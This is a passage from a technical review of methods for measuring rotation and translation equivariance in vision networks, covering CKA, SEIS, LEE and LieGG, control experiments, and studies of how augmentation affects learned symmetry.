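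Earlier studies often used cosine similarity for S, but its value depends on the average activation. For example, the maps (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are unrelated and have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 3 to every value gives (4, 2, 4, 2) and (4, 4, 2, 2), whose cosine similarity is 0.9, although the patterns are still unrelated. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean first, so it is 0 in both cases.

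This matters when comparing layers, because their average activations differ. Bruintjes and colleagues measured a 44-layer residual network after each block. Scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with activation size, compared with 0.11 for scores based on Pearson correlation. With cosine similarity, much of the apparent variation in symmetry between layers would therefore have been variation in average activation.

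The measure was validated on two three-layer networks built by hand. One had only round filters, so every channel was invariant to quarter turns. The other used the same filters with their corners cut off so that they became rotated copies of one another. The measure correctly found perfect invariance in the first network and perfect equivariance in the second.

The formula applies the transformation to feature maps, so the transformation has to map the grid of positions onto itself. This limits rotations to quarter turns, because other angles require interpolation.

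Taking the best match also inflates the score. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, and each map has 64 positions with independent random values. Two such maps typically have a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative, but the best of 64 will reach about 0.3 by chance. The formula also allows two channels to be matched to the same partner, and because it matches channels separately for each image, a channel's partner can change from one image to the next. In a real exchange of channels, each channel would have a different partner and keep it across images.

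The measure can also miss a simple transformation rule. In the edge example, the vertical response v becomes −v in the other channel. Their correlation is −1, so the search for the highest correlation rejects the correct channel.

### Comparing patterns of positions

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, give separate scores for equivariance and invariance without matching any channels. Their method has four steps:

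1. Record a layer's activations for a set of images and for the transformed copies. Arrange each set in a matrix with one row per position in the feature map and one column per combination of image and channel. For example, 100 images and 64 channels of 8 by 8 positions give 64 rows and 6,400 columns.
2. Reduce each matrix to the main spatial patterns, which together account for 99% of its variance.
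3. Find a weighted sum of the original patterns and a weighted sum of the transformed ones that correlate as strongly as possible. Repeat this for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This procedure is called canonical correlation analysis.
4. Average over the r pairs. With correlations ρᵢ and weights wᵢ and vᵢ, the scores are

equivariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

invariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

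If the transformation only moves features to other positions, the transformed activations are still predictable from the original ones, and the equivariance score is high. The invariance score is high only if the weights also stay the same.

Lin and colleagues tested this on one convolutional layer's activations for handwritten digits. Comparing the activations with themselves gave scores close to 1. When they shifted, rotated or rescaled the activations, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score fell sharply. Both scores were near zero for random activations. However, the test transformed the activations directly instead of the images, so the channels never changed places.

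When the equivariance is exact, the invariance score may not have a single value. Suppose a map has two positions whose values, a and b, are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and mirroring swaps them. If we pair the weights (1, 0) with (0, 1), and (0, 1) with (1, 0), both correlations are 1 and both cosines are 0, so the invariance score is 0. If we instead pair (1, 1) with (1, 1), and (1, −1) with (−1, 1), both correlations are still 1, but the cosines have absolute value 1, so the invariance score is 1. The score therefore depends on which pairing the software returns. This is less of a problem in trained networks, where the correlations usually differ from one another.

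### Mutual information

In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't fit a rule or match any features. It checks only whether the features of an image and those of its transformed copy determine each other. Let Y be the features of the original and Y′ those of the copy. The mutual information I(Y; Y′) is the number of bits that one reveals about the other, and the entropy H(Y) is the number of bits in Y itself. The normalized mutual information is

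NMI = 2 I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′))

For example, four equally likely outputs have 2 bits of entropy. If the transformed output narrows the original down to two of the four, I is 1 bit and NMI is 2/4 = 0.5.

In an exactly equivariant layer, the hidden action maps Y to Y′, and the action of the reverse transformation maps Y′ back to Y. Y and Y′ therefore determine each other, so the NMI is 1. An NMI below 1 rules out exact equivariance under any hidden action.

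The earlier test of a symmetric filter and an edge filter on small two-valued images used this measure. The NMI was 1 wherever the two responses determined each other, and 0.195 for the edge filter at 90 and 270 degrees. At 180 degrees the edge filter's response changes sign, so the NMI was still 1, but a measure of how much the response changed would have given a large error.

The researchers first had to simplify the filter outputs to 486 distinct values. Without this step, the symmetric filter had 45,707 distinct outputs for the 65,536 images, and its outputs still appeared to share 14.4 bits after the pairs were shuffled. With the simplified outputs, shuffled pairs shared only 0.8 bits. An output that occurs only once always has a single partner, so even a random pairing looks like a perfect rule. The activations of a real layer are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so the test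 is useless for them.

### Comparing similarities between images

For real layers, Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA), an existing method for comparing two sets of activations. It checks whether images that have similar features before the transformation also have similar features afterward. Let yᵢ be the features of image i after subtracting the average over all images, and let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of yᵢ and yⱼ. Let K′ᵢⱼ be the same for the transformed images. Linear CKA is

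CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ K′ᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables of inner products. It is 1 only if one table is a positive multiple of the other.

CKA is exactly 1 if a layer is equivariant and its hidden action is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves inner products. Exchanging channels and rotating the feature space are both orthogonal. Suppose f(gx) = Q f(x) for an orthogonal matrix Q. The average feature vector is multiplied by Q as well, so subtracting the average gives y′ᵢ = Q yᵢ. Then

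K′ᵢⱼ = (Q yᵢ) · (Q yⱼ) = yᵢ · yⱼ = Kᵢⱼ

The two tables are the same, so CKA is 1. A value below 1 therefore rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal hidden action.

A CKA of 1 doesn't prove that a layer is equivariant. Suppose a layer has a single feature, with the values 1, 2 and 3 for three photographs and 2, 4 and 6 for their mirror images. Doubling every value multiplies all the inner products by four, so CKA is 1. But mirroring the second photograph changes the feature from 2 to 4, while mirroring the first photograph's mirror image changes it from 2 to 1. The same feature value leads to two different results, so no hidden action exists. Including the mirror images among the original images reveals the problem, because CKA then falls to 0.02.

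A high score can also be trivial. Even raw pixels have a CKA of 1 at quarter turns, so an early layer may score high simply because it has kept most of the image.

### Exact equivariance with a low score

CKA can also be low when the equivariance is exact but the hidden action is not orthogonal. The next table compares four small layers, all exactly equivariant. In the last layer, mirroring the image swaps the responses a and b of two filters, but the second filter's weights are four times as large. We assume that h and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and we assume the same of a and b.

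| Channels | After the transformation | Channel matching | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four edge responses after a ReLU | The same four in a new order | 1 | 1 |
| h, v | −v, h | 0.5 | 1 |
| h, h + v | −v, h − v | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| a, 4b | b, 4a | 1 | 0.12 |

A fitted linear map would be exact in every row. In the third row, subtracting the second channel from the first gives h − (h + v) = −v, as required. The second and third rows contain the same information and differ only in how the layer stores it.

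The channels here have the same covariances before and after the transformation, so CKA equals the sum of the squared covariances between old and new channels, divided by the sum of the squared covariances among the old channels. For the third row, this gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/(1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 2/7.

Schlesinger and colleagues note that for groups such as rotations, any linear action becomes orthogonal after a suitable change of coordinates. This justifies using CKA for networks with built-in equivariance, because their designers can choose such coordinates. For networks that learn a symmetry from augmented data, Schlesinger and colleagues assume that the action is approximately orthogonal. However, Bökman and Kahl showed that the action on a ReLU layer can rescale channels as well as exchange them, so it isn't guaranteed to be even approximately orthogonal.

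The assumption matters less when comparing two networks of the same architecture, one trained with rotated images and one without, because any departure from it may affect both similarly. A low CKA score for a single network is harder to interpret. Schlesinger and colleagues mostly use CKA for such comparisons, and on most of their tasks, training on rotated data raised the last layer's score.

They also tested a nonlinear hidden action. For example, if a layer stores h, v and (h + v)², a quarter turn changes the third channel to (h − v)², which can be calculated from h and v but is not a linear combination of the three channels. In their version, which added squared responses to the output of the symmetric filter, the best linear map left a relative error of about 0.7, although the equivariance was exact. CKA was 0.74, well below 1 but far above the 0.007 for the edge filter. Assuming the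 channels keep their values gave errors of 1.36 and 1.40 for the two filters, both close to the 1.41 expected for unrelated features.

### Tests on networks with known symmetry

The clearest way to compare the measures is to apply them to networks whose symmetry is known. Schlesinger and colleagues did this with four networks that process sets of points in the plane. One had exact rotation equivariance by design, and the other three were ordinary fully connected networks. In this test, they divided the Lie derivative by the size of the features, so a lower LEE should mean more symmetry:

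| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA | Sensitivity to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 1.00 | 0.000 | 5.9 |
| Trained on rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 | 5.9 |
| Trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 | 6.1 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 | 0.008 |

CKA ranked the networks in the expected order, but LEE ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The equivariant network ranked last because LEE was computed on the assumption that its features should stay the same, but they rotate with the input. Its LEE of 1.00 fits this explanation, since the same assumption gave a Lie derivative of length 1 for a point on the unit circle.

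The untrained network's error is low for another reason. Its features barely respond to the input, as the last column shows, and Kvinge and colleagues suspected the same of their random networks. Dividing by the size of the features doesn't correct this, but CKA avoids the problem by subtracting the average first.

Neither result counts against Gruver and colleagues' main use of LEE, which was to measure class probabilities. But a wrong assumption about hidden features also made LEE fail on image networks built for various sets of rotations. LEE was computed as if feature maps rotate without exchanging channels, and it detected no equivariance in any of these networks, even though 1 − CKA dropped to almost zero at the angles for which each was designed.

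SEIS makes a similar assumption, though less obviously. It pairs each channel of the original with the same channel of the transformed copy and looks for a single rearrangement of positions that works for all of them. When Schlesinger and colleagues rotated only the positions of a set of features, SEIS correctly indicated that the information was still there. When they applied the true action of a steerable network, which also mixes the channels, SEIS indicated that the information was lost, because it was comparing channels that no longer corresponded.

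Lin and colleagues found that equivariance scores fall with depth in trained convolutional networks. Some of that fall could come from deeper channels changing places under the transformation, a case their validation test did not include.

### Searching for the transformation itself

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, reverse the problem. They assume that the output should stay the same and search for the input transformations that leave it unchanged. For a network F with a single output, a small linear transformation moves the input from x to x + tHx, where H is a matrix and t is a small number. The output stays the same, to a first approximation, if

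Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ) Hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0

Each input in the data gives one such equation for the unknown entries of H. For example, F = x₁² + x₂² depends only on the distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) gives 2H₁₁ = 0, the point (0, 1) gives 2H₂₂ = 0, and the point (1, 1) then gives H₁₂ = −H₂₁. Only the matrices that generate rotations satisfy these equations, so solving them identifies the symmetry without assuming rotation in advance.

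The equations of a trained network rarely have an exact solution, so the method finds the matrix H of fixed norm that changes the output least. The symmetry variance is the average squared change. If the true symmetry is known, the symmetry bias is the distance between H and the nearest matrix that generates that symmetry. For images, Moskalev and colleagues blur the pixels slightly and consider only 2 by 2 matrices acting on the pixel coordinates. These matrices have four unknowns and cover rotation, scaling and shearing, but not translation.

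In a validation test, LieGG recovered the rotations from a network trained on a function that is unchanged by rotations in five dimensions. Its two scores, symmetry variance and symmetry bias, were both zero for an untrained network with the symmetry built in. On rotated handwritten digits, LieGG found rotation in a six-layer network, but a mixture of rotation, scaling and shearing in a two-layer network with a quarter as many parameters. Across fully connected networks of different sizes, more accurate networks tended to have lower symmetry variance (a correlation of −0.49) and lower symmetry bias (−0.31). These correlations are moderate, so networks with similar accuracy can still differ quite a lot in symmetry.

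LieGG also ranked the four point-set networks correctly, with a symmetry variance of zero for the exactly equivariant one. But it tests only for invariance, so Schlesinger and colleagues built a network in three versions to see what happens with other outputs:

| Output | Symmetry variance | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| One invariant number | 0.00003 | 0.00000 |
| 64 invariant numbers | 0.00022 | 0.00003 |
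| 128 numbers that change with the rotation | 0.43667 | 0.00000 |

All three versions respect rotation, but LieGG failed to detect this in the third because its equations require the output not to change at all. The true rotation changed that version's output 87% as much as a random linear transformation did.

One could relax this requirement by adding a second unknown matrix B for the output. The condition would become J_f H x = B f(x), where J_f is the Jacobian of f. This condition would still be linear in the unknowns, so the same method could solve it, but it would allow for only linear hidden actions.

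### An error that CKA barely registers

CKA can also stay high when a layer is damaged in a way that matters. Schlesinger and colleagues took a network built for rotation equivariance, whose true hidden action they knew, and reduced the resolution of its feature maps. They did this both directly, which causes aliasing, and after blurring, which reduces it. The relative equivariance error in the table uses the true action:

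| Feature maps | Rotation | Equivariance error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 90° | 0.000 | 1.0000 |
| Full resolution | 115° | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Reduced directly | 115° | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Blurred, then reduced | 115° | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Reducing the resolution without blurring raised the equivariance error by 62%, and blurring beforehand removed most of this increase. CKA hardly changed, and was lowest for the blurred version. Aliasing alters every feature a little but leaves the similarities between images almost the same. For shuffled pairs of images, CKA was only about 0.04 to 0.07, so the high values for matched pairs reflect a real correspondence. But CKA can be 0.999 while the equivariance error is above 20%, so it is a poor test for aliasing.

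## Choosing a measure and running controls

No measure works for every purpose, so the choice should depend on the research question. For example, CKA can stay near 1 while a layer's equivariance error exceeds 20%, and LEE can rank an exactly equivariant network last.

| Question | Measure | What it assumes | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output change as it should? | Equivariance error, class agreement | A known rule for the output | Symmetry inside the network |
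| How bad is the worst case? | Search over a grid of angles and shifts | A fine enough grid | Failures between grid points |
| How fast does equivariance fail as a rotation starts? | LEE, the mean squared rate of failure | A known rule for the output | Mirror symmetry, or symmetry only at quarter turns |
| Do similarities between images survive in a hidden layer? | CKA | A hidden action that preserves inner products | Most aliasing, and many other hidden actions |
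| What is the hidden action? | Fitted linear map | A linear rule and enough images | Nonlinear rules |
| Does the layer contain rotated copies? | Channel matching by correlation | One channel takes over from another | Copies spread over several channels |
| Do features move or stay in place? | SEIS, which correlates patterns of positions | The same movement in every channel | Exchanges of channels |
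| Are the weights close to mirror-symmetric? | GCNN barrier, the accuracy lost by averaging with a mirrored copy | Correctly paired channels of equal scale | Symmetry that needs rescaled channels |
| Which transformations leave the output unchanged? | LieGG | An invariant output | Outputs that change predictably, mirror symmetry |

Two measures with different weaknesses are often more useful than one. For example, if CKA is low but a fitted linear map predicts the features of new images accurately, the layer probably has a linear hidden action that changes inner products.

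Aliasing needs a measure of the error itself, because CKA barely registered the damage in the downsampling experiment by Schlesinger and colleagues.

### Four controls

A score of 0.9 means little without knowing what the same test gives in cases where the answer is known. Four controls provide such cases:

| Control | Expected result | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant network | No error for the built-in transformations | A wrong hidden action or a mistake in the code |
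| Untrained network of the same design | A baseline, not necessarily zero | Crediting training with an effect of the architecture or of nearly constant features |
| Shuffled image pairs | Similarity near zero | Similarity that arises by chance |
| Raw pixels without a network | No error at quarter turns | Damage from rotating the image |

The equivariant control needs no training, because its architecture guarantees the symmetry for any weights. However, downsampling can break that guarantee. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, show that a network built for quarter turns is exactly equivariant only if every layer satisfies

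(i − k) mod s = 0

where i is the width of the layer's input, k is the width of its filter, and s is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. For instance, a three-pixel filter that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1–3 and 3–5 of a five-pixel row. The same groups result if it starts from the other end. In a six-pixel row, it misses the last pixel when it starts from the left and the first pixel when it starts from the right.

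Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small group-equivariant network to distinguish an image from a copy rotated by 90 degrees, which an invariant network cannot do. The network succeeded perfectly with an image 32 pixels wide and failed with one 33 pixels wide. A tester who used the 32-pixel version as a control might blame the measure for an error that comes from the network.

Shuffling means comparing each image's features with those of a different image's transformed copy. The result is not always zero. SEIS, for example, gave unrelated images an equivariance score of 0.14 in a test by Schlesinger and colleagues. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the pairs K times and compute

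p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

With 199 shuffles, none of which reaches the real score, p is 1/200, or 0.005. This is evidence that the two sets of features are related, but only weak evidence of equivariance, since a photograph and its rotated copy have something in common anyway.

If the tester reports the best of many scores, they must run the same search on the shuffled version, because a larger search finds higher scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues make this point about searches over pairs of layers. The same applies to channel matching, which keeps the best partner for each channel.

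### The resampling floor

The raw-pixel control measures how much of the error could come from the rotation software. Schlesinger and colleagues computed 1 − CKA between 128 handwritten digits and their rotated copies on a 29 by 29 pixel grid. The result, which they call the resampling floor, was exactly zero at quarter turns and between 0.00011 and 0.00013 at the other angles they tested.

They then ran the same test on a convolution layer built for 16 rotations. At the angles between quarter turns, its error averaged about three times the floor. Both the error and the floor disappeared on a grid of 113 by 113 pixels, so the excess came from the layer amplifying the damage to the image, not from a wrong symmetry. An error above the floor can therefore still come from resampling.

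The floor was far too small to explain the main results, in which the largest errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.51 depending on the network. But it applies only to that measure and those images. CKA is insensitive to interpolation, so a floor of 0.0001 doesn't mean that rotation barely damages an image. Photographs with fine detail may also have a higher floor. The tester should recompute the floor with the same images and score as the main test.

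### Blank corners and other traces of rotation

Rotating a square photograph by 45 degrees within its original frame leaves about 17% of the frame blank. If the software fills this area with black, the rotated image contains four black triangles that were not in the original, and some of the measured error may be the network's response to them.

Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they filled the gaps in rotated images with black during training and with reflected pixels during testing, or the reverse. To check whether the problem was the content that rotation cuts off, they also surrounded every image with enough black to keep all of it in view. An ImageNet classifier trained on these images was only 24% accurate at the worst rotation, compared with 45% for the usual version. Lost content was therefore not the main problem, though the tilted outline of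 the photograph was still visible.

Removing the black corners may not remove every trace of the rotation. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and rotating the image also rotates the faint grid between them. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) found that some networks trained to estimate a photograph's angle had learned to infer it from this grid. Compressing each image again after rotation suppressed the effect. The grid is less useful for classifying objects, but quarter turns avoid the problem because they keep its lines horizontal and vertical.

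Woehrer avoids black corners by cropping the rotated image to the largest upright rectangle that fits inside it. This works for estimating angles but is awkward for measuring equivariance. At 45 degrees, the crop keeps half the area of a square photograph, and resizing it to the original width enlarges everything by a factor of 1.41, so the test would measure rotation and enlargement together. The circular crop used by Edixhoven and colleagues is better. It blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so the visible area is the same at every angle. They applied it during both training and testing. With a pretrained network, the tester can apply it only at test time, to both the originals and the rotated copies, and should check how much it lowers accuracy.

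### Symmetric stimuli

A handwritten 8 looks almost the same upside down, so nearly any network will give similar features for the two versions, even one that has learned nothing about rotation. Bruintjes and colleagues therefore left the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8 out of their rotation experiments.

A set of images can also be symmetric when no single image is. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, a May 2026 paper by Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), gives an example with four neurons that respond to directions on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the preferred direction, with negative values set to zero. Suppose we test them with four stimuli:

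| Stimuli | Response to the first stimulus | Inner product for neighboring stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The same, rotated by 45° | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| The same, rotated by 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The responses in every row determine the direction exactly, so the layer has a hidden action for any rotation. The CKA between the first and third rows is 1 because a 90-degree rotation makes the neurons exchange responses. Between the first two rows it is only 0.82, because the hidden action at 45 degrees is not orthogonal and CKA misses it.

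If all directions are equally common, training doesn't favor one placement of a network's four neurons over another. Two networks can then do the same job equally well but represent the similarities between stimuli differently. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found this in 1,000 small networks trained to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their preferred angles grew (a correlation of −0.91), but a network's preferred angles had no clear relation to its accuracy.

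The effect weakens when more neurons of the same breadth cover the circle. The similarity of two stimuli a quarter turn apart can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, but only by about 0.1 with eight. A test is worth repeating with a different set of images, since the choice of stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect.

### Features that hardly vary

The untrained network that ranked first on LEE had features that barely changed under rotation because they were nearly the same for every image. Dividing the error by the typical distance between the features of different photographs reveals this problem, as it does for outputs.

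In channel matching, a channel with the same value at every position has no defined Pearson correlation. The tester should exclude such channels and report how many there were, since counting them as perfect matches would inflate the score.

### Too few images

CKA compares tables of inner products between images. With many features and few images, the feature vectors of unrelated images are nearly perpendicular, so the largest entries in each table are those that compare an image with itself. Any two such tables look alike. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the CKA of unrelated random data. If both sets have P features and N images, it simplifies to

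CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

The last feature layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 features after averaging over positions. For random data of that size, CKA would be about 0.95 with 100 images and still 0.51 with 2,000. Real features are correlated with one another, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can still make a useless result look good.

Debiased CKA corrects for this by leaving out the comparisons of each image with itself and adjusting the averages to match. When Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices, debiased CKA stayed near zero however many features they added. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a bias remains if the tester records only a sample of the features, so it is safer to use all the channels.

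### A protocol for ResNet-50

Suppose we want to know whether a pretrained ResNet-50 is equivariant to rotation. The numbers of images and the angles below are illustrative choices.

1. **Question.** Record which pretrained weights are under test. Treat invariance of the class probabilities and equivariance of the hidden layers as separate questions.
2. **Transformations.** Start with the three quarter turns, which need no interpolation. Then test 5, 15, 30 and 45 degrees with the circular crop on all images, including the originals. Repeat the quarter turns with the crop to see what it changes.
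3. **Images.** Take 2,000 ImageNet validation photographs from many classes and resize them to 225 by 225 pixels. At this size, every downsampling layer satisfies the rule from Edixhoven and colleagues, while at the usual 224 none does. Set aside photographs that closely match their own rotated copies, and report the results with and without them.
4. **Layers.** Record the first convolution, the end of each of the four main stages, the averaged features before the classifier, and the class probabilities.
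5. **Output measures.** Report accuracy, class agreement and the average change in the probabilities at each angle. Add LEE for very small rotations.
6. **Hidden-layer measures.** Compute debiased CKA for each layer. The first stage ends with 831,744 features per image, for which ordinary CKA would give about 0.998 on random data. Where the score is low, fit a linear map on at least 10,000 other photographs and test it on the original 2,000. Use channel matching to look for rotated copies.
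7. **Controls.** Run the same code on several untrained ResNet-50s, an exactly equivariant network, 199 sets of shuffled pairs, and raw pixels. For angles other than quarter turns, also rotate each photograph forward and back before running the network. Any change in the features then comes from resampling.

Suppose the last stage gives these illustrative values of debiased CKA for a quarter turn:

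| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.70 |
| Untrained ResNet-50s | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Exactly equivariant network | 1.00 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.00 |
| Raw pixels | 1.00 |

The equivariant control passes, so the code can detect the symmetry. The score of 0.70 rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal hidden action. It is also clearly above the untrained networks' scores, so training has made the similarities between photographs more stable under rotation. The score doesn't mean the layer is "70% equivariant", because CKA is not a percentage of symmetry.

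Other results would support different conclusions, all limited to the tested weights, photographs and angles:

| Result | What it would justify saying |
|---|---|
| The equivariant control has an error at quarter turns | Nothing about ResNet-50 until the tester fixes the code or the control |
| The class probabilities barely change, but differ between photographs | The output is approximately invariant; the hidden layers may or may not be equivariant |
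| The output tolerates small angles but not quarter turns | The network is robust to small rotations only |
| CKA is high, but no higher than in untrained networks | The layer preserves similarities, with no evidence that training helped |
| CKA is low, but the fitted map is accurate on new photographs | The layer is approximately equivariant with a linear rule that CKA misses |
| CKA is low and the fitted map is poor | The test found no accurate linear rule; a nonlinear one remains possible |
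| Channel matching far exceeds its shuffled score and that of untrained networks | Training probably produced some rotated copies, which the tester can then inspect individually |
| The error at other angles is similar to that from rotating forward and back | Resampling could explain the error |

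## How much symmetry standard networks learn, and what increases it

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues surveyed 410 pretrained ImageNet classifiers that varied widely in design, size and training. For each, they computed the local equivariance error (LEE) of the output under very small shifts, rotations and shears. Higher accuracy correlated strongly with lower translation error, and the same trend appeared for rotation and shearing. Among classifiers of equal accuracy, CNNs had no significant advantage over transformers and Mixers, even for translation, the one symmetry that convolution builds in.

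Gruver and colleagues explain this by noting that all three kinds of network contain layers that cause aliasing, such as activation functions and normalization, so none starts out exactly equivariant. A large network with a good training recipe can then learn the symmetry in its augmented data, whatever its architecture.

The trend doesn't prove that equivariance makes a classifier accurate, because something else could improve both. For example, a more confident network can have a lower LEE even if shifts disturb its internal scores just as much. The trend was similar for two other measures that used shifts of up to 10 pixels, so it isn't limited to tiny shifts. But one of them, class agreement, also rises with confidence.

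### A blur filter against scale and training

Some models in the survey differ mainly in one respect. Zhang's blur filter, which reduces aliasing before downsampling, lowered the translation error of a ResNet-50. In two model families, one of transformers and one of CNNs, larger models had lower errors than smaller ones. One architecture also had a lower error when trained on more data. Increasing model size or training data could reduce the error by more than the filter did.

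Newer training recipes also reduced equivariance error. ResNeXt-50 is almost the same network as ResNet-50, and its error fell when other researchers trained it with newer augmentations or with a method that adds unlabeled photographs. Gruver and colleagues describe this gain as larger than the blur filter's in one place and about equal to it in another, so "comparable" is the safest description. The newer augmentations rely on Mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. Neither is obviously related to shifting an image. The recipes changed several things at once, so the survey can't show which change mattered.

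### Inside the networks

Bruintjes and colleagues (2023) measured equivariance in the hidden layers of four CNNs, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, all trained on ImageNet. They matched channels by correlation on 2,000 photographs, using diagonal shifts of 1 to 32 pixels and rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The CNNs had more translation equivariance than the transformer and the Mixer in their early and middle layers. Much of this difference must be built in rather than learned, since convolution moves features along with the image. In all six models, the equivariance and invariance scores for translation were the same, so the networks did not use different channels for different shifts.

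For rotation, the CNNs again had higher scores before the final pooling step, which averages the features over all positions. After pooling, the transformer had the highest score. The order among the CNNs also changed. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 had the most rotation equivariance in their hidden layers and the least in the final one, while two EfficientNets did the opposite. We can therefore infer little about a network's earlier layers from a high score at its end.

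The early layers of all six networks scored higher for equivariance than for invariance to rotation. We would expect this if those layers contain rotated copies of features, as Olah and colleagues found by inspecting InceptionV1. However, chance matches between channels also raise the equivariance score without affecting the invariance score.

Bruintjes and colleagues also ranked the six models by accuracy and by symmetry. For translation, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly in the final layer and to some extent in the early and middle layers. For rotation, they showed little correlation in any layer before pooling. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the results for hidden layers are suggestive at best.

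In 2026, Lin and colleagues applied SEIS, their pair of scores for equivariance and invariance, to another set of ImageNet models. They combined rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image and changes of scale of up to 10%:

| Network | Equivariance from first to last layers | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (CNN) | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | Low in the middle, 0.14 at the end |
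| EfficientNet-B0 (CNN) | Relatively high throughout | 0.28 at the end |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, then 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, then 0.12, then about 0.09 |

The transformer's low starting score probably comes from its patches. At the usual image width of 224 pixels, a 5% shift is about 11 pixels, which is less than one 16-pixel patch, so it changes what is inside every patch. The early layers of a CNN have a much finer grid of positions, so their features can shift with the image.

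The transformer's position vectors, which mark where each patch belongs, also affect the score. Removing them from a trained network lowered its average equivariance from 0.56 to 0.47, and shuffling them or replacing them with noise had about the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that position vectors make the features more consistent. But the network had learned to rely on these vectors, so removing them also damages its features in other ways. Training a transformer without them would be a better test.

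### Whether these results conflict

The survey found no advantage for CNNs, while both studies of hidden layers found one. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | 410-model survey | Six-model study | SEIS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the network | Output | Hidden and final layers | Hidden layers |
| Shifts | Close to zero | 1 to 32 pixels | Up to 5% of the width |
| Rotations | Close to zero | Quarter turns | Up to 15° |
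| What counts as symmetry | Output stays the same | A channel has a matching partner | Positions rearrange consistently |

The results for translation are compatible. A transformer can show less translation symmetry than a CNN in its middle layers and catch up by the output, because averaging over patches discards most of the information about position. The six-model study also found that translation symmetry in the final layer tracked accuracy better than other kinds of symmetry did, which agrees with the survey.

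For rotation, the size of the turn probably matters more. People often tilt a camera by a few degrees but rarely by 90, so an accurate classifier of ordinary photographs has to tolerate small tilts but rarely needs to handle quarter turns. A network can have either tolerance without the other. The small number of models in the second study could also have hidden a moderate correlation.

The studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Larger models had lower equivariance errors in the survey, but Bruintjes and colleagues found less equivariance in wider networks. They found this in a controlled experiment, in which they trained the networks themselves and changed one thing at a time.

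### Augmentation

Training on transformed images is the clearest way to increase a symmetry, but only some transformations help. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation at a time, three times each, and measured its response to shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random crops, which move the object within the frame, increased translation equivariance in the middle, late and final layers. So did RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image transformations. Mirroring and CutMix did not clearly increase it, and CutMix lowered it in the middle layers. CutMix alone is therefore less likely to have caused the improvement that the survey found with the newer training recipe, though the two experiments measured different parts of different networks.

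Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In the deepest layer, these transformations raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41, so greater equivariance did not require less invariance. Both scores also rose in ResNets with 50 and 101 layers. In a separate run of standard training, both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data.

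Augmentation had a different effect in a network that labels every pixel of an image. Such a network has an encoder, which reduces the resolution, and a decoder, which restores it. In the encoder, augmentation raised both equivariance and invariance, as before. In the early decoder layers, it raised equivariance from about 0.44 to 0.63, but invariance stayed low. This fits the task, because the labels have to move when the objects do.

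In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues compared training on rotated data with training on ordinary data across six tasks, with several architectures per task and ten runs of each. The tasks included recognizing and colorizing images and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress. Training on rotated data increased the similarity score (CKA) of the last layer on most tasks, but not on colorization. They suggest that colorization depends more on texture than on position. If so, a network could learn to color rotated images well without making its features more consistent. An experiment with images whose colors depend on the arrangement of their parts could test this explanation.

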